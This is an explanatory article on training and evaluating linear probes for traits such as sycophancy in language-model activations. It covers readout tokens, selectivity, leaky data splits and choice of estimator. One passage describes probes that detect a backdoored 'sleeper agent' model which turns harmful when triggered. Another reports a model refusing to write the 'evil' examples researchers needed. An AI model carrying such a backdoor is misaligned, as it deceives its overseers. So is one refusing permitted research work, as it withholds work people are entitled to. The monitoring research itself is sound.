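# Linear probes for traits at a chosen token: training, selectivity and acceptance thresholds

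## What a trait probe measures

A linear probe is a small statistical model that turns a large language model's internal activity into a single number. Researchers fit it to labelled texts, then use it to score new ones. A trait probe is a linear probe whose number should track how strongly a text expresses a disposition or state, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery), extraversion or calm. Calling these "traits" implies nothing about feelings. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they stress that their results do not imply any subjective experience in the model.

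Developers use such readings to watch for shifts in a model's character and to find training data likely to cause them. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) demonstrates both uses for sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to make up facts. A newer use is research into model welfare. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) lists emotion probes among its welfare assessment methods, alongside the model's self-reports and behaviour.

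### Tokens, layers and the chat template

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers, which runs to several thousand entries in a mid-sized model. The model's layers work on these vectors in order, and each layer adds something to the vector at every token. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the update at layer ℓ in a form that simplifies to

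h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

A token's starting vector h(0) depends only on which token it is. The attention part of each layer brings in information from other tokens (in a chat model, only from earlier ones). The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each token's vector separately. The vector at one token after a given layer is called an activation, and a probe usually takes this as its input.

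A chat model receives a whole conversation as one long string. The string follows a fixed format, called the chat template, with markers that show where each turn ends and who speaks next. A few tokens, the same in every conversation, separate the user's last message from the model's reply. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses two open model families, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3, whose templates have different markers that match one for one at this boundary. The first token closes the user's turn, the next names the assistant as the next speaker, and the last is a newline, after which the reply begins.

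These fixed tokens are convenient places for a probe. The newline starts from the same h(0) every time, so any difference in its activation between conversations must come through attention to the earlier text. Sofroniew and colleagues compared two messages from a cheerful user who has taken Tylenol for pain, identical except for the dose, which was 1,000 mg in one and 8,000 mg in the other. The "terrified" score in the later layers was higher for the overdose, and the gap peaked at the colon after the word "Assistant", which is the last token before the reply in their format and is the same in both cases.

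The readout token is the token whose activation the probe scores. A probe that reads at the colon produces its score before the model starts its reply, and the score does seem related to what follows. Across eight prompts, Sofroniew and colleagues found that scores at the colon correlated at 0.87 with average scores over the first twenty tokens of the reply, against 0.59 for scores at the punctuation mark that ended the user's message. With so few prompts, the difference between the correlations deserves more weight than their exact values. The researchers also found that their emotion vectors tracked whatever emotion was relevant to the current stretch of text, and did not persistently follow the state of any one character. So a high "calm" score at the colon concerns the upcoming reply and is weak evidence about the model's temperament in general.

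### The probe score

The probe score is

s = w·h + b

where h is the activation at the readout token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant, which some probes leave out. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If activations had only three entries, then h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.5, 1, 2) and b = −0.5 would give s = 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

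The trait direction, which is easily confused with the probe's weights, is the vector along which activations shift when the text expresses the trait more strongly. If activations average (3, 1) for calm replies and (1, 1) for other replies, the trait direction for calm is (2, 0). Some ways of fitting a probe use this vector as the weights w, while others produce weights that point in a somewhat different direction.

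A linear score can detect only what the model represents along a direction. Suppose activations have two entries, and the trait is present at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) but absent at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The activations fully determine the trait, which is present exactly when the signs differ. But for any weights w and bias b, the two scores with the trait average to b, and so do the two without it, so no linear probe can score both activations with the trait above both without it.

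A probe with an extra nonlinear layer would solve this problem easily, but its success would be hard to interpret because the probe itself might have computed the property from other information in the activation. Barez and colleagues warn that a flexible enough probe can even construct the property out of noise. Keeping the probe linear makes success more informative but failure less so, because a trait may be present in a form that no single direction captures. Whether traits lie along directions is an empirical question. The survey describes the linear representation hypothesis, the general claim that concepts lie along directions, as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

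### How far apart the scores lie

The score has no natural unit, so a score of 0.5 means little without other texts' scores for comparison. Standardised separation (d) is the difference between two groups' mean scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, which is the typical spread within a group. If sycophantic replies average 3 and other replies average 1, with a pooled standard deviation of 1.25, then d = (3 − 1) / 1.25 = 1.6.

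AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. If three sycophantic replies score 3, 2 and 0.5, and two other replies score 1 and 0, the sycophantic reply scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. When both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A d of 1.6 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.87.

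Unlike those two measures, the false-positive rate requires a cutoff above which a score counts as high. It is the share of trait-free examples that score above the cutoff, so if 10 of 200 trait-free replies do, the rate is 5 percent.

All of these numbers depend on which two groups of texts are compared. Changing the trait-free group can change them drastically, even if the probe stays the same.

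### Decodable, selective, used

A high AUROC on fresh examples supports the claim that the trait can be decoded from the activation, meaning that the probe's score separates texts with the trait from texts in the comparison group. People who build trait probes usually want to claim more, such as that the probe responds to the trait alone or that the model uses the probe's direction to produce its output, but neither claim follows from decodability.

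An invented case shows the gap between the first two. Suppose a researcher fits a sycophancy probe on replies that gush over bad poems and replies that criticise the same poems curtly. Sycophantic replies average a score of 3 and curt ones average 0, each with a spread of 1. That makes d = 3 and the AUROC 0.98, which looks excellent. But the gushing replies were also the friendly ones, and the probe has in fact latched on to friendliness. Birthday wishes, thank-you notes and kind but accurate explanations average 2.8 with the same spread. Assuming bell curves, the scores fall out like this:

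| Kind of reply (invented) | Mean score | Share above 1.5 | Share above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.0 | 93% | 69% |
| Curt and honest | 0.0 | 7% | 1% |
| Friendly and honest | 2.8 | 90% | 62% |

The probe barely separates sycophantic replies from friendly honest ones, with a d of 0.2 and an AUROC of 0.56, where chance is 0.5. The researcher could not have learned this from the original 0.98, even with more poems, because the comparison group contained nothing that was both friendly and honest.

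Researchers use "selectivity" for two different measurements. Random-label selectivity compares the probe with an identical one fitted to randomly assigned labels. The sycophancy probe could pass this test easily even if it detects friendliness, because friendliness is a real pattern in the activations. Concept selectivity compares the probe's response to its trait with its response to other real concepts, and the same probe would fail this test if friendliness were one of those concepts.

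Real probes give some reason to take the invented one seriously. Sofroniew and colleagues tested their emotion vectors at the colon on twelve messages, each written to evoke one emotion without naming it. The "loving" vector was active for the message about a thirty-year marriage, but also for the other eleven, including an eviction notice, a break-in and a colleague who steals credit. They think this is because the model tends towards empathetic replies whatever the user's mood. That may well be right, and if so, the vector detects something true about the reply. But anyone who had looked only at the marriage message would have thought the vector was far more specific than it is.

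A second probe in the same work failed more plainly. The researchers trained it on several kinds of dialogue to detect a speaker's lasting emotional state, including emotions the speaker hides. On held-out dialogues, it chose the right emotion out of fifteen between 39 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, where chance is under 7 percent. But when they ran it over a large collection of ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had fitted quirks of its training dialogues.

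A probe can work very well without showing what its direction represents. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt switches it to harmful behaviour. The experimenters took short exchanges in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. Their probe was the difference between the average final-token activations for the two answers. Its AUROC for triggered behaviour was above 0.99, although the fitting examples need not contain the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The experimenters explained that triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. The probe is therefore good enough for an alarm, but its accuracy doesn't justify calling the direction "danger".

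A probe can read a direction that the model does not use. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer draws on. A probe will read those too. The usual check is steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and seeing whether behaviour changes. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "blissful" vector at the tokens describing an activity, the model's preference for that activity rose by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, a rating computed from pairwise choices. The "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. This is decent evidence that the directions influence stated preferences, but it does not show that a probe is selective. Adding the friendliness direction from the invented case might well make replies more flattering, even though the probe measures friendliness rather than flattery.

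### Accepting a probe and calling the trait present

Researchers tend to use "the threshold" for both the acceptance threshold and the score cutoff. The acceptance threshold is the standard a probe must meet on collections of test examples before anyone uses it as a readout of the trait. A laboratory might require an AUROC of at least 0.9 against ordinary replies and at least 0.8 against friendly honest ones. Once a probe meets that standard, researchers use the score cutoff to classify individual activations. An activation counts as showing the trait if its probe score s is above the cutoff, for instance s > 1.5.

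A probe's d and AUROC, however high, do not determine where the cutoff should go. Adding 10 to the constant b raises every score by 10 and leaves d and AUROC unchanged, but a cutoff of 1.5 would then flag nearly everything. The cutoff depends on the scores themselves and on how many false alarms and missed cases the user can tolerate.

A careful choice of cutoff also cannot make up for a probe that should have been rejected. The sycophancy probe above would meet the laboratory's requirement of 0.9 against curt replies but fail its requirement of 0.8 against friendly replies. If its owner skips the second test and raises the cutoff from 1.5 to 2.5 to reduce false alarms, the false-positive rate among curt replies falls from 7 percent to under 1 percent. But the probe then misses 31 percent of the sycophantic replies and still flags 62 percent of the friendly honest ones.

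## Training a probe at one token

The hypothetical sycophancy probe measured friendliness because the sycophantic replies in its training data were also the friendly ones. No fitting method could have fixed that, so most of the work in training a probe is preparing the examples before fitting.

### From a description to labelled replies

The researcher first defines the trait precisely enough that someone else could use the definition to grade a reply. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) defines sycophancy as agreeing with the user regardless of correctness, and scores replies for it with a written rubric. Under that definition, a warm reply that corrects the user's mistake is not sycophantic. With a looser definition, such as "flattering and agreeable", graders would have to rely on their own judgment for such replies.

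Next the researcher gets a model to write replies with and without the trait, usually by giving it pairs of opposed system prompts, the instructions a chat model receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic's pipeline for extracting persona vectors, its name for trait directions, generates the prompts automatically from the trait's name and description. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) rebuilt the pipeline for a tool that predicts the personality of custom chatbots. For each trait, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of system prompts. One pair for empathy contrasted deep understanding and compassion with detachment and a focus on facts. Haiku also wrote 40 situations, such as a close friend unexpectedly losing their job. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, then answered every situation under all ten prompts, producing 400 replies.

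Both groups of replies deal with the same situations, so a probe can't separate them by topic, but it can still separate them by anything else the prompts change. A model told to be detached will probably also write shorter replies, and using five differently worded prompts won't help if they all have that side effect. For sycophancy, the obvious fix is to add friendly, honest replies to the trait-free group. The method of eliciting the trait also matters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried several and found that all of them gave vectors that could steer the model, but each brought out different aspects of the trait.

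Some researchers replace the opposed prompt with a neutral one. *BILLY* (2025), which merges persona vectors for creative tasks, compares replies in a persona with replies under an ordinary prompt like "You are a helpful assistant." This is closer to how a monitor is used, since most replies it checks are ordinary and few are the opposite of sycophantic. But the contrast is small when the model shows the trait even under the neutral prompt. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) examined 53 traits in two open models. Without any intervention, both models scored at least 70 out of 100 on all nine task-related traits, such as curiosity and collaboration. For traits like these, the researcher needs a prompt that suppresses the trait.

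Models don't always follow a system prompt, so a judge, usually another language model, rates how strongly each reply expresses the trait. Karny and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate replies from 0 to 100. They kept replies to the positive prompts that scored above 50 and replies to the negative prompts that scored below 50. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also required the replies to be coherent, and they found that their judge's scores agreed well with human ratings. This check matters because if the judge scores warm replies as sycophantic, the probe will learn the same error.

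Filtering can undo the matching of topics. If a model refuses to be cold about bereavement but not about a lost job, the bereavement questions remain only in the set of replies that aren't cold. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) avoids this by keeping a question only when both of its replies pass the judge. Filtering can also leave one set empty. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to write any "evil" examples. The researchers extracted the vector from a fine-tuned variant that complied, and adding it to the original model raised the judge's "evil" score to about 62 at the most effective setting.

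To compute a persona vector, the researcher first averages the residual-stream activations at a given layer over all the tokens of each reply that passes. The persona vector for that layer is the mean of these averages over the positive replies minus their mean over the negative replies. Researchers often choose a layer by steering with the vector from each candidate. Zeng and colleagues found that the best layer was most often 20 in Qwen3-8B and 15 in gpt-oss-20b, so a layer that works in one model is at best a first guess for another. For a probe, accuracy at reading the trait is a better criterion than steering, because the layer that steers best may not be the one that reads the trait best.

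### Recording the activation

To train a one-token probe, the researcher runs each conversation through the model and saves the vector at the readout token after every layer, with no averaging across tokens. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) indexes an activation by layer, model component and token position. A usable description of a probe has to state all three.

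Tokenisation mistakes are easy to make without noticing. Chat templates usually insert a beginning-of-text marker, and tokenising the finished string again can add another. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports that a probe on a Mistral model had an AUROC of 0.534, close to chance, with the duplicate marker in place. Removing the duplicate changed both the AUROC and the choice of layer. Printing the tokens around the readout position for a few conversations catches such errors.

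A probe trained at a token before the reply may detect the instructions in the prompt rather than the trait. Suppose a researcher fits a probe at the newline just before the reply, using conversations with opposed system prompts and the same questions. Activations at the newline can then differ between the groups only because of the system prompts. The probe may separate the groups perfectly by detecting an instruction to flatter, but fail on a model that flatters without being told to. Deleting the system prompts doesn't help, because the text up to the newline is then identical in both groups, and so are the activations.

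At such a token, the researcher needs the conversations themselves to vary. One way is to keep a single system prompt, collect several replies to each of many user messages, and label each message by the share of replies that the judge calls sycophantic. If the readout token is inside or after the reply, an easier option is to run the saved reply through the model again without the system prompt that produced it, so that any remaining difference must come from the question and the reply.

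### Dividing the data

The researcher divides the examples into training, validation and test sets before fitting anything. They fit the weights on the training set, choose the layer and other settings on the validation set, and calculate the final figures on the test set. Trying many layers inflates the best validation result, so the researcher has to allow for this when setting an acceptance standard.

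All replies to a question should go into the same set, either training or test. If there are ten replies per question and individual replies are split 80/20 at random, almost every test reply shares its question with replies in the training set. The probe can then do well on the test by memorising features of particular questions. This data leakage can distort a score in either direction.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports two distortions caused by splitting related examples between the training and test sets. Its dataset contains pairs of replies, one that people preferred and one they rejected. One probe used the difference Δ between the two replies' activations, and the dataset included both Δ and −Δ with opposite labels. If a linear probe without a constant classifies Δ correctly, it must also classify −Δ correctly. The two were often on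 opposite sides of the split, which inflated the reported accuracy of 84.5 percent. Another probe scored single replies. For 74 percent of its test replies, the training set contained the other reply from the same conversation, which had the opposite label. The probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label, so its accuracy was only 21.75 percent, where chance is 50.

Leakage also makes the choice of layer unreliable. With a random split of paired examples, *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* found an accuracy of 0.244 at layer 8. Keeping pairs together raised that to 0.56, while the best layer reached about 0.88. A ranking of layers based on the leaky split would have been close to noise.

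The effect of a grouped split varies a good deal. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), which tests detectors of false answers on questions about scientists, keeping all questions about one person on the same side of the split lowered the score of a small neural network from .904 to .765. In another set-up on the same model, the score fell by only .009. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) kept all variants of a problem together and found that AUROC changed by no more than 0.003 in any of five models. Running a grouped split takes no extra effort, and it is the only way to know whether the effect is large or small in a given case.

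Grouping by question doesn't catch every duplicate. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) traced suspiciously good results to short or templated replies whose averaged activations were nearly or exactly the same. The fix was to find duplicate vectors and keep each cluster on one side of the split. For a trait probe, stock refusals and one-line answers are the most likely sources of such duplicates.

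A probe trained on five pairs of system prompts should be tested on at least one new pair, and preferably on questions in another format, because new questions alone are not a sufficient test. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that appeared to distinguish three modes of reasoning. The examples came from three datasets with different layouts, and the paper concludes that the probes had detected the layout. The same error can occur with trait datasets whenever the positive and negative examples come from different sources.

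### Four ways to fit the weights

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean activations at the readout token with and without the trait, and let δ = μ₊ − μ₋. This δ is the trait direction as estimated from the examples. Let Σ be the covariance matrix within the groups, averaged over the two. Its diagonal holds the variance σⱼ² of each entry j, and the other cells record how pairs of entries vary together. Four estimators are in common use:

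| Estimator | Weights w |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | δ |
| Difference in means scaled by variance | δⱼ / σⱼ² for each entry j |
| Linear discriminant (LDA) | Σ⁻¹δ |
| Regularised logistic regression | the w that minimises the average of −log pᵢ, plus α‖w‖² |

In the last row, pᵢ is the probability the probe gives to the correct label of example i. The probe gives the trait a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = w·h + b is the probe score. The penalty α‖w‖² discourages large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for example, fits this kind of probe to the last token of a sentence and picks α on a validation set. Logistic regression finds b along with w. For the methods in the other three rows, a common choice is to set b so that a score of zero lies halfway between the two group means.

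A small example shows why the variances matter. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries, with variances of 1 and 9, and the trait raises the mean of both by 1, so δ = (1, 1).

With the difference in means, w = (1, 1) and the score is the sum of the entries. The groups' mean scores differ by 1 + 1 = 2. The variance of the score is 1 + 9 = 10, so the standard deviation is 3.16 and d = 2/3.16 = 0.63.

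Scaling by variance gives w = (1, 1/9). The mean scores now differ by only 1 + 1/9 = 1.11. But the variance of the score is also 1 + 9/81 = 1.11, so the standard deviation is 1.05 and d = 1.11/1.05 = 1.05. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.77.

The two entries carry the same signal, but the noise in the second has three times the standard deviation. The difference in means weights them equally, so the second entry supplies half the signal and nine tenths of the variance. A probe that ignored the second entry would do much better, with d = 1. Scaling by variance does slightly better still, because it gives the noisy entry a small weight and so uses the information it contains.

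Variance scaling treats each entry separately, so it doesn't account for noise that entries share. Suppose two entries each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the trait raises only the first, by 1. Difference in means and variance scaling both use only the first entry and get d = 1. LDA gives weights proportional to (1, −0.8). The second entry carries no information about the trait by itself, but its noise is correlated with the noise in the first, so subtracting 0.8 times it raises d to 1.67. These weights don't point along the trait direction, (1, 0), so a good probe's weights can be a poor description of how the trait changes the activations.

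Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, restate the classical result behind these examples. For any weights,

d(w) = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

and no choice of w gives a larger d than Σ⁻¹δ, for which d = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). When the entries are uncorrelated, Σ⁻¹δ is the same as variance scaling, and the squared separations of the entries add up. In the first example they are 1 and 1/9, and the square root of their sum is 1.05, so no linear probe could have done better. When every entry also has the same variance, all three formulas give the same direction. If the two groups follow multivariate bell curves with the same covariance, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) adds, no score of any kind has a higher AUROC than LDA's. Under the same conditions, logistic regression with unlimited data and no penalty would arrive at the LDA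 direction.

### Choosing an estimator

All of this assumes that the researcher knows Σ, which is the hard part. For activations with 4,096 entries, Σ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and a persona-vector dataset might have 400 replies. With fewer examples than entries, the estimated matrix has no inverse at all. The standard solution is shrinkage, which replaces Σ with

(1 − γ)Σ + γτI

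where τ is the average variance of the entries, I is the identity matrix and γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 this is ordinary LDA, and at γ = 1 it gives the difference in means. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which uses LDA to tell human writing from a model's, regularises the covariance with the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, a method of choosing the amount of shrinkage from the data.

The shortage of data also affects logistic regression. With more entries than examples, some set of weights will almost always separate the training groups perfectly, and without a penalty the weights would grow without limit. The choice of α therefore matters about as much as the choice of estimator. Because the penalty applies to the raw weights, its effect depends on the scale of each entry, so it is sensible to standardise the entries first.

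The gap between estimators can be large. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compared three for detecting made-up answers. The difference in means had an average AUROC of .834, LDA with shrinkage .920 and regularised logistic regression .952. Most of the improvement therefore came from taking the covariance into account. The study suggests that the remaining .032 gain may reflect groups that aren't normally distributed, or the way the penalty selects among entries.

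Another comparison is more relevant to traits elicited with system prompts. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) changed prompts to vary six properties, including a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. The six mean differences pointed in largely the same direction, and a single component accounted for at least 68 percent of their variation in every model. According to the study, this is because they mostly reflected the fact that the prompt had been modified. Probes trained for the same properties had nearly orthogonal weights, with cosines of at most 0.15 in one large model.

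This is a good reason not to rely on raw mean differences when every positive example has a special prompt. It is weaker evidence that the trained probes measured six separate things, because probes with weights at right angles can still give correlated scores if the entries they use vary together. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity between two probes sometimes barely predicted how well one would work on the other's data, with an R² as low as 0.06. A version that accounts for covariance had an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition they tried.

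For a probe used only as a readout, regularised logistic regression is a reasonable default once there are a few hundred varied examples, and LDA with shrinkage is a good check on it. Variance scaling suits smaller datasets in which some activation entries are far noisier than others, since it needs only one variance per entry. The difference in means has nothing to tune and is hard to overfit, so it makes sense with very few examples. It is also the natural choice for describing the trait direction or steering along it. Because it is simpler, it is preferable to logistic regression if the two perform about equally well on held-out templates.

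A fitted direction can have a good AUROC even though other directions may work about as well. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports two directions, derived from mean differences, that were about 73 degrees apart but detected harmful requests almost equally well, each under the extraction protocol that produced it.

### Using a persona vector at a single token

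A persona vector is computed from activations averaged over whole replies, but people often apply it at one token. Karny and colleagues score a custom chatbot by projecting the activation at the last token of its system prompt onto vectors fitted to replies. Participants in their study misjudged the scores for eleven of fifteen traits. This shows that participants misjudged the chatbot only if vectors fitted to replies still measure the traits at the end of a system prompt.

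The loss of averaging is the easiest effect to calculate. A vector's average score over all tokens equals its score on the average activation, so a persona vector effectively uses scores averaged over the whole reply. Suppose replies with the trait score 2 points higher on average than other replies, reply means within each group have a standard deviation of 1, and token scores vary independently around their reply's mean with a standard deviation of 2. For replies of 100 tokens, the average score has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4/100) = 1.02 within each group, so d = 2/1.02 = 1.96. The score at a single random token has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4) = 2.24, so d falls to 0.89.

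A fixed template token may be less noisy than other single tokens, because much of the variation between tokens comes from differences in the words themselves, and a template token is the same in every reply. So the noise at a chosen token could be larger or smaller than the noise in an average over the reply, and the researcher has to measure it.

The trait may also shift activations in a different direction at the chosen token. If δₚ and Σₚ are the mean difference and the covariance at token p, the persona vector v achieves a separation of

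dₚ = v·δₚ / √(vᵀΣₚv)

This is zero if v and δₚ are at right angles, even if another probe could read the trait well there. A poor result from a borrowed vector therefore doesn't show that the trait is missing at that token. The typical activation also differs between positions, which shifts all the scores by the same amount, so a cutoff chosen on averaged replies would not work at that token.

Persona vectors do carry over to some extent, and Anthropic uses them to monitor traits before the reply begins. Its researchers don't claim to know why this works, but they suspect that a persona is a hidden factor that persists over many tokens, so its recent expression predicts its expression in the near future. That seems plausible for a stable trait such as formality, but less so for something that comes and goes within a reply, such as a single flattering remark.

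It is usually better to fit a new vector at the readout token. This takes little extra compute because the activations come from the same run of the model. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes vectors at the first generated token as well as over the full response, and *Persona Matters* (2026) also computes them at the last token of the prompt. The response-averaged vector then serves as a baseline. If a vector fitted at a token before the reply does much better, the researcher should first check that it isn't detecting the system prompt rather than the trait.

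### How many examples a probe needs

Published pipelines use a few hundred replies per trait or fewer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues paired each of 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, which gave 100 replies per trait before filtering. Whether that is enough depends mainly on how varied the trait is.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The training sets had 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. When one model wrote the data, going from 80 to 590 examples raised the AUROC only from 0.913 to 0.928 for high-stakes situations, but from 0.724 to 0.932 for following instructions. These probes combine linear scores from every token, so the exact numbers may not apply to a probe at one token.

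To find out why, Checkervarty divided each concept into kinds of conversation. Instruction-following, for instance, included unjustified refusals and answers that contradict a supplied document. In every concept, a probe typically needed 7 to 11 generated examples of one kind to make half of its eventual gain on that kind. The concepts differed in how well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others. The AUROC on the other kinds was 0.98 for high-stakes conversations and 0.80 for instruction-following.

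The paper turns this into a rough rule. If a concept has K kinds and the AUROC from one kind to the others is T, a mixed dataset needs about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind. Suppose sycophancy comes in three kinds: praising weak work, endorsing false claims, and dropping a correct answer when the user objects. If T is 0.7, then R = 1 + 2 × 2 × 0.3 = 2.2, and a probe that needs 10 examples of one kind to make half its gain would need about 22 mixed ones. Reaching the plateau takes several times more. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured value in 12 of 14 cases with real data and 8 of 13 with generated data. None of the three concepts is a personality trait, so it is better for planning a dataset than for declaring one sufficient.

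Sometimes positive examples are scarce because the model rarely shows the trait. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied probes trained on one to ten positives to detect either spam emails or dishonest answers by a model that knew the right ones. Using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty), rather than equal numbers of positives and negatives, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage almost disappeared.

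Extra negatives help only to a limited extent, and the variance of the mean difference suggests why. If an entry has variance σ², the error in its estimated mean difference has variance σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Five of each gives 0.4σ². Five positives and 1,750 negatives give about 0.2σ², the same as ten of each. Adding any number of negatives to a balanced dataset therefore improves the estimated mean difference no more than doubling the dataset would, although the extra negatives also help to estimate the covariance.

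Adding more negatives also does not make up for a narrow set of positives. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested their email probes on spam text messages, training with all the negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered recall, the share of spam caught at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, by 0.031. Doubling the number of positives with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Expanding the set ten or twenty times with generated examples made the probes worse, apparently because they began to fit the style of the generated text.

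## Evidence from comparing token positions

In a chat model, the activation at a token depends only on the text so far. At the last layer it determines the prediction of the next token, and at earlier layers later tokens can use it through attention. A single activation therefore mixes information about what the text has expressed with preparation for what comes next, and the mixture changes from one token to another.

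Suppose an angry user gets a calm reply. If the "angry" score is high at the user's last word and low just before the reply, the score tracks the current speaker. If it is high in both places, it may reflect angry words anywhere in the conversation. This comparison shows which stretch of text a score relates to, but not which trait the probe measures. For example, the hypothetical probe that detects friendliness would track the speaker just as well as a real sycophancy probe.

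### The question each position answers

| Readout | What the score can depend on | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's message | The conversation up to that point | What has the user expressed? |
| Template token just before the reply | The same text and the markers that open the assistant's turn | What is the model about to express? |
| A token inside the reply, such as "yes" | The conversation and the reply so far, including that word | What is the model expressing here? |
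| Last token of the reply | The conversation and the whole reply | What has the reply expressed? |
| Mean over the reply | Every token of the reply, with equal weight | How strongly does the reply express the trait overall? |
| Maximum over the reply | The highest-scoring token | Does the trait appear anywhere in the reply? |

Which token counts as the "last token" depends on how the researcher formats the text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, apply the chat template before they read the last token of a prompt, so they read a template token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses raw text, so its last token belongs to the text itself. The two positions may be only a few tokens apart in a conversation and still give very different scores.

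A probe at an answer token can succeed by recognising the word there, because the activation starts from that word's vector. This happens if sycophantic replies mostly say "yes" and honest ones mostly say "no". Including honest replies that agree with the user solves this problem. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use a dataset in which a user who claims to be a professor states a belief and asks for the model's opinion. A reply counts as sycophantic only if it agrees with a false belief. In 29 percent of the trait-free examples, the user is right and the reply agrees, so a probe that only detects agreement would misclassify these. They also read activations only at the reply's tokens, because a probe at the tokens of the user's claim could succeed by detecting whether the claim is true.

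In Bajwa and Poesio's data on high-stakes requests, template tokens made up 53 percent of the tokens in a training example. These tokens are the same in both classes, and the researchers excluded them because they were diluting the average. That was sensible for an average over a whole prompt, but individual template tokens can still be informative. For example, the colon after "Assistant" is a good place to read what the model is about to express.

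### Readings just before the reply

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages to separate the user's emotion from the emotion of a suitable reply. In one, a user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. In another, a user says that AI systems make them nervous. The researchers scored each message at its final punctuation mark and at the colon after "Assistant", which comes almost immediately afterwards. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.11. The "loving" score rose at the colon in every case.

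The colon scores correlated more strongly with the reply (0.87, as already mentioned) than the scores at the user's punctuation did (0.59). These figures make it unlikely that the vectors at the colon simply reflect the user's mood. They give less evidence of how well a colon score predicts differences between replies. If the correlation covers all emotions and messages together, a vector such as "loving", which is high before every reply, can raise it without distinguishing one reply from another.

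If the three correlations all came from the same set of scores, the readings at the punctuation mark and the colon would together explain nearly all the variation in the reply's scores. That share seems too high for twenty sampled tokens, so the 0.11 may come from a different selection of emotions.

Other comparisons, like the one between two doses of Tylenol, keep the readout token the same and change the text before it. In one, a user describes a marriage as going either really well or really badly, then adds an identical passage about an anniversary party. At the word that differs, the "happy" scores differ most in the early layers. In the shared passage, the scores differ little in the early layers but still differ in the late layers, and this difference is very pronounced at the colon.

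Negation shows a similar pattern. At the emotion word, the early layers give a high score for that emotion whether or not the user feels it. By the late layers, the score for the negated version falls to almost zero. So an early-layer probe may respond to the word "calm" in "I am not calm", even at a token where a later layer would give the right answer. A position comparison needs to state the layer and ideally cover several.

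Scores in the late layers can also reflect the emotion of someone other than the speaker. Sixteen scenarios described one person with one emotion and a second person with another, then referred back to each of them. For example, when a pronoun referred to a calm friend, the "calm" score rose in the later layers, even though the friend was not part of the conversation. A high score inside a reply might therefore reflect the emotion of someone the model is writing about. Measuring at the colon before the reply reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the reply may begin by describing someone else's feelings.

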